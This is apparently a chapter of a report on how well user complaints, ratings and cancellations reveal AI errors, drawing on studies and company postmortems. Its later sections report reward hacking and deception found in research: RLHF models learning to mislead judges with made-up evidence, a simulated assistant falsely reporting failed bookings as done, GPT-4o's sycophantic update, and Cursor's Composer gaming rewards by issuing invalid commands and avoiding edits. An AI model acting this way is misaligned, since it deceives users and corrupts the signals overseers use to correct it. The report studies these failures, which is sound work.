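This kind of selection makes it hard to learn from long-standing users. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing similar tasks, and about 4 after further adjustments for factors such as country and model. The experienced users were also more likely to refine their work with Claude over several exchanges and less likely to hand it over with just an instruction.

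Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the data leave out people who signed up long ago and have since stopped using it, so the successful users may simply be the ones who stayed. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. If it overlooked a wrong answer that the user had accepted, the conversation counted as a success, so the result is weak evidence about whether experienced users catch more silent failures.

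Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked more directly at failures. They used AI models to label ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 by how skilfully the person used ChatGPT and whether anything went wrong. Their main analysis covers about 21,000 conversations. The most fluent users refined their requests and questioned the answers, while the least fluent mostly accepted them.

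At least one failure occurred in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. Fluent users attempted harder tasks, which explains some of the difference. But 59% of their failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof use "visible" in a different sense from a crash or a failed test, since it depends largely on whether the user reacted to the problem in the conversation. For every 100 conversations, their percentages work out like this:

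| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64 | 24 |
| Failure was visible | 38 | 3 |
| Failure was invisible | 14 | 21 |

The remaining failures were a mixture of the two. On these figures, a company hears about failures mostly from its skilled users, although unskilled users have more failures that nobody mentions. Skilled users also remained a small share of all users throughout the 27 months.

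This is behavioural evidence, but it doesn't show that practice makes people better at checking, because Potts and Sudhof labelled individual conversations and did not follow the same people over time. The result is also partly circular, because objecting to a wrong answer makes a user more likely to be labelled fluent and makes the failure visible. The newest model in the data was GPT-4.1 mini, so current products probably fail less often on the same tasks.

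A second behavioural study suggests that users check less when the work looks finished. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In the about 12% of conversations that produced a document, code or something similar, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

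Anthropic offers several explanations. A polished result may seem to need no checking, or accuracy may matter less for tasks like app design. People may also have checked the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out everyone who took the first answer and stopped there. Those people probably questioned Claude less, at least within the chat.

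Surveys can ask about checking that workers do outside the chat, but they rely on self-reports. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in August that 97% of workers still put human judgement first. *No AI takeover* (Human Resources Director, 2026), an article about findings from the careers site Resume Now, says workers seem to treat AI as an extra source of information rather than an authority. Two months later, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them.

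Both reports could be accurate, because a person can start from their own judgement and still not check what the AI adds. So the 97% figure is poor evidence that workers would notice an error.

Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones, which should show whether people question Claude more or less as they get used to it. Measuring whether they catch more of its errors is harder, because someone has to know where the errors are. A researcher could do this by planting errors in the work of the same volunteers over several months and telling only some of them what they had missed.

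## What do complaints, ratings and cancellations tell the company?

Unlike researchers who plant errors, a company doesn't know where its product's errors are, so it has to infer them from what users do after reading an answer. Users may object, rate the answer, ask for another, cancel their subscription or do nothing.

### How often users object

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer AI model, classified 62,557 of the conversations as containing a failure. In 12% of these the failure was visible, meaning the user reacted to it, and in 79% it was invisible. The other 9% were mixed, with the user reacting to some problems but not others.

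A company relying on complaints and corrections would have some reason to look at about 21% of the failed conversations. Potts and Sudhof conclude that it would catch only 12% of failures, but the mixed conversations also contain a reaction.

Deciding whether a long conversation failed is hard even for a strong AI model, so Potts and Sudhof split the task into two steps. Three models first checked each conversation for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user. Opus then read a short report of those signals, without the conversation, and decided whether there was a failure and what type of failure it was.

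GPT-5.4 repeated the second step on 10,000 conversations and agreed with Opus 94% of the time. Their kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84. But both models read the same report, so a mistake in it could lead them to the same wrong label. When they read only the conversations, kappa fell to 0.62 overall and to 0.46 for the "invisible" label. None of these scores compares the models' labels with people's, although Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 conversations by hand while drawing up the categories.

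The models agreed fairly well on whether a user had corrected the AI (a kappa of 0.70) but less well on whether the AI had made a factual error (0.49). The total of 62,557 failures is therefore quite uncertain, even if users really did say nothing about most failures.

Three types of invisible failure were by far the most common, and each outnumbered all the visible failures:

- **The walkaway:** the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved, and the user doesn't say why.
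- **The silent mismatch:** the AI answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it.
- **The confidence trap:** the AI confidently gives wrong information and the user accepts it.

Rarer types included the "death spiral", in which the AI kept giving much the same answer despite corrections, and conversations in which it contradicted itself or drifted off topic. Visible failures were most closely associated with software development, and silent mismatches with creative writing.

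### Did users miss the failures or just not mention them?

An invisible failure in this study can be one that the user noticed. Potts and Sudhof define it as a case where "the user gave no overt indication that there was a problem". Their instructions to the AI describe a user who "did not catch it or react to it". Someone who saw at once that an answer was useless, closed the window and searched the web fits both descriptions. So the 79% measures how rarely users complain within the conversation, and it can't be turned into a detection rate.

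In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so the record can't contain a reaction to the AI's answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. That is a fairer measure of how often people speak up when they keep talking, but it probably understates the invisible share. Noticing a mistake is a good reason to write a second message, so longer conversations include a disproportionate number of people who noticed one.

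The models in these conversations are very old, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is useful evidence, although Opus graded its own answers along with the others.

The finding about visibility is much weaker, because no user saw the new answers, so nobody could object to them or walk away. The most common label was still "the walkaway", but here it can only mean that the AI judge thought the answer left the request unmet. The rerun can show which mistakes newer models still make. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking a needed question in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original models. Studies with real users are needed to find out whether today's users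 would notice such mistakes.

### Why silence is hard to read

Satisfied and disappointed users can both end a conversation without replying. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and users notice 30 of the errors. Suppose also that 80% of users who think their answer was right end the conversation there, while 60% of those who noticed an error do the same and the rest write back to object.

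In that case 794 conversations end after the answer. In 720 of them the answer was right, in 56 it was wrong and the user didn't notice, and in 18 the user noticed the error and gave up. Wrong answers make up 9.3% of these conversations, compared with 10% of all answers, so the company learns almost nothing about whether an answer was right from the conversation ending there.

Companies record other behaviour as well, but each kind has more than one explanation:

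| What the company sees | A natural reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A good rating | The answer was right | It was friendly, confident or what the user hoped to hear |
| A bad rating | The answer was wrong | It was right but slow, unwelcome or badly laid out |
| A request to regenerate the answer | The first one was bad | The user wanted several to choose from |
| Heavy editing of the AI's text | It contained errors | The user was adjusting the style |
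| No editing | The text was good | Nobody read it closely |
| A long session | The user is getting a lot done | The user is struggling to get one thing right |
| A cancellation | The product made too many mistakes | The project ended, the price rose or a rival released something new |

Ratings at least refer to a particular answer. But people usually give them soon after reading it, when a silent failure still looks like good work. A company that trains its model on ratings may also teach it to please people rather than to be accurate, as happened with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Edits can be more informative, because the company can see whether the user changed a date or an adjective. But users do much of their editing in other programs, where the company can't see it.

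Time spent and usage can badly mislead a company, because a product that needs three attempts at a task generates more activity than one that needs only one. In spring 2026, customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that they were reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a bug that also made the agent forgetful. Anyone who looked only at usage could have mistaken the bug's effect for growing enthusiasm.

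Cancellations affect the company's income most, but they are a poor way to find faults. In the subscription example, if users notice 10% of failures, the good product loses 0.1% of its customers a month because of failures and the bad one loses 0.5%. If another 2.5% leave each month for unrelated reasons, the totals are 2.6% and 3.0%. A company would need about 27,000 customers of each product to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a month. Large AI companies have far more customers than that, but they rarely have two matched groups to compare. Instead, they compare one month with the previous one, and a price change or a rival's launch could easily move cancellations by more than 0.4 percentage points.

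OpenAI found a way to learn more from user departures in October 2025, while investigating complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team looked for links between hourly user retention and details of each request, such as the software version, the time of day and the hardware that served it. Separate tests had shown slight problems on some older hardware, and the retention analysis gave that finding some support, so the team removed the hardware.

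This works because users don't choose their hardware and probably don't know which kind they are using. If people served by one kind leave sooner than people served by another at the same time of day, the price or a rival's launch is unlikely to be the reason. But the comparison can find only faults that users notice and that affect some hardware more than the rest. If every machine gives the same wrong answer about liver tests, retention won't differ between them.

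### How users noticed that Claude had got worse

The best evidence for user feedback comes from August and September 2025, when users noticed a decline in Claude that its maker's tests had missed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Effect | Dates | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
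| Some servers were misconfigured | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional answers from three models |
| A compiler error, in the software that translates code for the chips | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | From 25 August, with the last fix on 12 September | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, likely for some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

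Some users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It started investigating about three weeks later, in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The misrouting lasted a month before the first fix.

A calculation shows why the early reports were easy to overlook. Suppose users complain about one in 200 ordinary answers and one in 20 answers affected by the fault. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, complaints rise by about 7%, which an unusually busy week might also cause. If it affects 16%, they rise to almost two and a half times the normal level.

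The share of requests affected grew on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change. It had no clear way to match online complaints to its recent system changes.

The complaints also varied between groups of customers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%, so customers there had almost nothing to notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the faults produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

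Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements didn't detect the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test. The compiler error was also erratic, and the same request could work once and fail the next time. The error had existed for months, but a workaround hid its effects until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

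Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis too. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its engineers have limited access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. A customer who complained through the product therefore gave the engineers evidence they could examine, unlike one who quietly left. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

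Users could tell that Claude had got worse, but not why. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, which suggests it knew some customers suspected it of cutting quality to save money. Customers couldn't easily check whether the statement was true, a problem Velasevic and colleagues tried to solve with their contracts.

Users noticed problems that the tests missed because many of them had been giving Claude similar work for weeks and could compare the new answers with earlier ones. Many were also programmers, who find out fairly soon when code doesn't run. Some of the symptoms, such as Thai characters in an English sentence, were obvious to anybody.

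This makes the episode weaker evidence about errors present from the start. If Claude had always overlooked exceptions in the later clauses of contracts, no user would have remembered a time when it didn't, and complaints wouldn't have suddenly jumped. User feedback can be a good way to detect sudden changes and still reveal little about how reliable the product was before them.

### The same problem in 2026

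After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. Further faults still reached customers. In January 2026, Thariq, who works on Claude Code, thanked users for reporting a problem that Anthropic had introduced on the 26th and removed on the 28th.

People outside the company were by then running their own daily test of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks. In the same online discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, warned that running 50 tasks once a day was too noisy and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If the agent solves about half of its tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 50 attempts and about 2.5 for 1,500 attempts (300 tasks run five times).

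A longer episode began on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before it answers, because long pauses were making the program look frozen. On 26 March it introduced the bug that made the agent forgetful. The agent was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it kept doing so at every later step of the session. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at coding.

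The forgetfulness bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own staff, who used the product every day. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction about short answers had also passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop, but only after Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation. Anthropic credited the discovery of the problems to people who had used the feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

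Users' complaints and behaviour can conflict, as they did after the change to the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. A company that relied on usage data might have concluded that they were happy with it. Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks in response to the complaints.

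The complaints may not have represented most users. People often keep a default because they haven't thought about it, but many may also have preferred faster answers. One user wrote on the forum Hacker News that they hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that repairing the damage had taken them perhaps a day. Someone whose tasks were easy may never have noticed a difference. Complaints come mostly from people who push the product hard enough to find its limits, so the company can learn a lot from them about faults but little about what the average customer wants.

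In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, one customer, benvanik (2026), used Claude to analyse records of 6,852 sessions and linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning didn't affect how much of it the model did, but acknowledged two other changes that would have. The customer had good evidence that something had changed, but the two sides disagreed about the cause, and only Anthropic could see inside the system.

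Cherny asked people to submit the conversations in which they had seen problems, so that the team could tell a fault from ordinary variation. Cherny read the five that one user supplied and found that Claude had made up details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, at steps where it had done no reasoning. The steps with a lot of reasoning were correct. A low rating could not have shown this pattern. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had covered the complaints in Fortune by 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its full explanation.

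OpenAI's Codex investigation found several small problems but no single large one. Tibo reports that public complaints had been growing for weeks while the team saw nothing wrong in its own use of the product or in its main measurements. The team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the machine that had produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. One bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer. Users could hardly miss it, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

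Some users noticed a real problem but misjudged its cause. They reported that tasks were taking much longer, although the system's response times had improved. In a few of the reported conversations, the team found that the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time at each attempt. Users had also adopted more complicated setups and were running more sessions long enough that Codex had to summarise its earlier work, which reduces its accuracy. Customers can get worse results from an unchanged product when they use it for harder tasks.

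The investigation also missed a fault that, according to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, was in a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025 and was still there when OpenAI published its findings at the end of the month. The fault changed the settings under which Codex ran other programs, but only on some computers. Fitch explains that there was no obvious error message because the system "just quietly falls back", so a user might notice only that it felt slow. Fitch, a user, worked out the cause and reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, with measurements and instructions for reproducing the fault.

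## Does the effort to keep users remove errors or hide them?

Companies also use feedback to train their models. If enough people give a thumbs-up to a certain kind of answer, later versions will produce more of it. This makes a product more reliable when users approve of correct answers, but when they approve of answers that only look correct, it can replace errors they would notice with errors they won't.

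### How approval becomes training

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. They may be paid raters or ordinary users.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of.
3. The original model writes many new answers, and the reward model scores them.
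4. The company adjusts the original model so that it produces more answers like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones.

Unless the raters check the facts, nobody does. A model can therefore raise its score by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose it gets a share p of questions right, and raters approve of a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

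A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If the model is right 70% of the time and raters approve of 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 78.5%. Getting 80% of questions right would raise that to 84%. Making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve of 58% of them would produce the same increase. The training rewards both changes equally, so the model is likely to learn whichever is easier. On questions too hard for the model, arguing better for a wrong answer may be much easier than finding the right one.

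By the same formula, if raters approve of 85% of wrong answers, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% increases approval by only one percentage point. Errors that are hard to notice therefore weaken the training signal as well as the threat of customers leaving.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF removes errors or hides them. They had small language models answer questions about long passages and write programs, then asked people to judge each model's work from before and after RLHF. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

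For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments that people had made of similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the coding questions, they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

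| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct after the training in any of the three cases. People caught about 70% of the wrong programs before the training and 52% afterwards. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from more than half to about a third. Customers would have ranked the trained models well above the untrained ones despite almost no gain in accuracy.

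The untrained reading model's arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed that it was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

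The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from what the training rewarded.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other AI models playing the users. In one setting, a user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking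 had succeeded, so a real passenger might not learn of the failure until they got to the airport.

Williams and colleagues then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users still had no ticket and did not know that the tool had failed.

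In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Without anyone intending it, the model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, and it encouraged things like drug use only with them. Schwartz and Wilde's informed customers, who never see the harmful answers, can't protect anyone from this. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often failed to detect the change in the model.

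No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such strategies when ratings reward them, but it provides little evidence of how often real ratings reward them.

Both 2024 studies used small models that are now very old, and later evidence is more mixed. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 situations in which a chatbot might take over a decision that users should make themselves, such as a moral judgement about a partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change the share of these "disempowering" answers. This harm differs from those in the 2024 studies, and picking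 among 32 answers probably has a weaker effect than a full training run. But the result suggests that a broader reward can avoid making a problem much worse without doing much to remove it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger test came from a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

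Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which tracked ratings and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. It released the update despite their concerns because users seemed to like it.

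The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Public complaints had forced OpenAI to act. The Decoder (2025) reported that the reversal followed complaints about the model's tone, and Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

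Oddly, users liked the model in a test but objected to it within days. One possible reason is that a flattering answer is pleasant to receive but looks ridiculous in someone else's screenshot. People may also enjoy the first few compliments and then tire of them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports the second explanation. In it, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

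OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let some volunteers try new versions early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when A/B tests look good. These changes matter because complaints worked only once the flattery had become extreme, and a version half as flattering might have passed the same tests without drawing news coverage.

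### What users reward

Milder flattery was common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that caused the outcry.

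In their most realistic experiment, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. It was told to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version rated its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Both groups described the AI as objective or fair about equally often, so few people in the approving group seem to have noticed the flattery.

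The 13% probably overstates what a company would lose by making its chatbot more candid. The comparison was with a chatbot that condemned the user, which many people would avoid. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral answers as agreement. They also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they came back. Still, if even a small preference for flattery affects what people use, a company that makes its chatbot less flattering will lose some business to one that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

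Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference in users' ratings of real conversations with Claude. They used an AI model to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or write their romantic messages word for word. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

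A few conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, and most went on believing it, unaware of the harm. Users who had acted on Claude's words or moral judgements gave ratings far below average, because they often noticed the harm and expressed regret. One typical comment about a message Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me".

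The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, so a company could have good average ratings and still be training on a few thousand very bad conversations.

Users can also reward the appearance of evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by two anonymous chatbots that could search the web. People preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. In their statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones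 (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, where zero would mean no relationship). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

This is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. But a model trained on these votes would be rewarded about as much for adding an irrelevant link as for adding a useful one, and irrelevant links are easier to find.

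### The price of saying "I don't know"

An AI could avoid many errors by answering "I don't know" when it would otherwise have to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the tests companies compete on discourage this. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it names a date and no chance if it answers "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when the guess was more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt scoring like this.

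Users may also encourage an AI to guess, because they can penalise only the errors they notice. Suppose an AI's guess on a hard question has a 30% chance of being right, and users notice 30% of wrong answers. The guess will be wrong 70% of the time, but only 21% of users will notice an error and be disappointed. Saying "I don't know" may disappoint nearly all of them.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that people prefer a made-up answer to a refusal, even when they doubt the answer. They showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI, which included correct answers, false answers and, for most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare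 but not when they were frequent.

Participants rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused to answer as no more accurate than those of one that always answered. A reputation for caution could in theory make people trust such an AI's answers more, which would give a company a reason to let its product admit ignorance. Given this result, though, users would blame the company for the refusals without crediting it for the errors it avoided.

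The researchers chose these questions, though, so participants had little at stake in the answers. People who need the answer for their work can feel differently. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, an AI tool for research on policy and economic development. Most welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work, and some treated it as a prompt to rephrase their question. But one warned that they would leave if AVA admitted not knowing too often: "I'm just going to go and use Google".

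Users have some good reasons to dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one of Meta's Llama models had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. When an AI refuses a question, users can't easily tell whether it would have answered wrongly or could have given a good answer.

But a refusal can leave users better off when the AI would otherwise be wrong. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 108 people sorted sentences into categories, and wrong suggestions led to significantly worse results than no suggestion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* used questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without it and nearly twice as confident.

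### When feedback does track quality

Programmers often find out quickly whether an AI's work is good, so their reactions should make better training data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, bases much of its training on these reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject.

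In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but they can add up when a company releases several versions a day.

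Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a broken request to read a file. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making far fewer edits, and changed the reward.

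Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated environment because they are trying to get something done. An attempt to cheat them "essentially becomes a bug report". That is a fair reply to Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users had no real task to complete. But in both of Cursor's examples the model avoided work, and users and engineers can easily see when that happens. If Composer learned to write code that people keep but that fails six months later, it would score better on the same measurements. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident in code that still contained a silent defect, and they would presumably have kept it.

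Automatic tests don't fully solve this either. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from existing software, asked the model to rebuild them and used tests to score the result. The training still led to unexpected gaming of the reward. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programs became more misleading because the training rewarded passing two simple tests.

So feedback on an answer is more reliable when something other than the user's first impression has already tested the answer and the user can see the result. Feedback isn't reliable just because it concerns code.

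| Feedback | What has tested the answer by then | How a bad answer can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up straight after reading | Only the user's own knowledge | By sounding right or flattering the user |
| Vote between two answers | The other answer, if the user compares them closely | By being longer or citing more pages |
| Code edit that the user keeps | Whatever the user has run so far | By failing only in unusual cases or much later |
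| Passing automatic tests | The cases that the tests cover | By failing everywhere else |
| Rating after acting on advice | The consequences that the user has seen | By causing harm that the user doesn't recognise |

Companies could improve the feedback by waiting longer for it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect this to happen with coding agents as tasks get longer, because users will respond less often but will judge finished work. Waiting helps less with medical advice, because a patient falsely reassured about a liver test is unlikely to go back a year later and change the rating.

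## When have users left, and who found the fault?

Competition seems to have rewarded safety in self-driving cars but not in social media feeds, though both depend on AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Among self-driving companies, Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety. By 2025 Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had been forced to sell its unit. Tesla fits this pattern less clearly, since critics have often accused it of using customers as beta testers and it isn't yet clear how that will affect the company.

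Social media companies have arguably paid too little attention to the harm their recommendation algorithms may do, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on such algorithms more. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference between social media and driverless cars partly by how easily harm can be traced to a company. A driverless car that hits someone damages its company's reputation at once because everybody can see whose car it was, but when a teenager becomes depressed after years of scrolling, even researchers disagree about whether the feed contributed.

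This is plausible, but the two industries differ in many ways. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that society has had a century to develop standards for road safety. Social media companies also earn most of their money from advertisers, who may not mind a feed that is bad for the people reading it. And safety can affect a company's success without any customer leaving, as it did at Cruise.

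### Cruise lost its permits first

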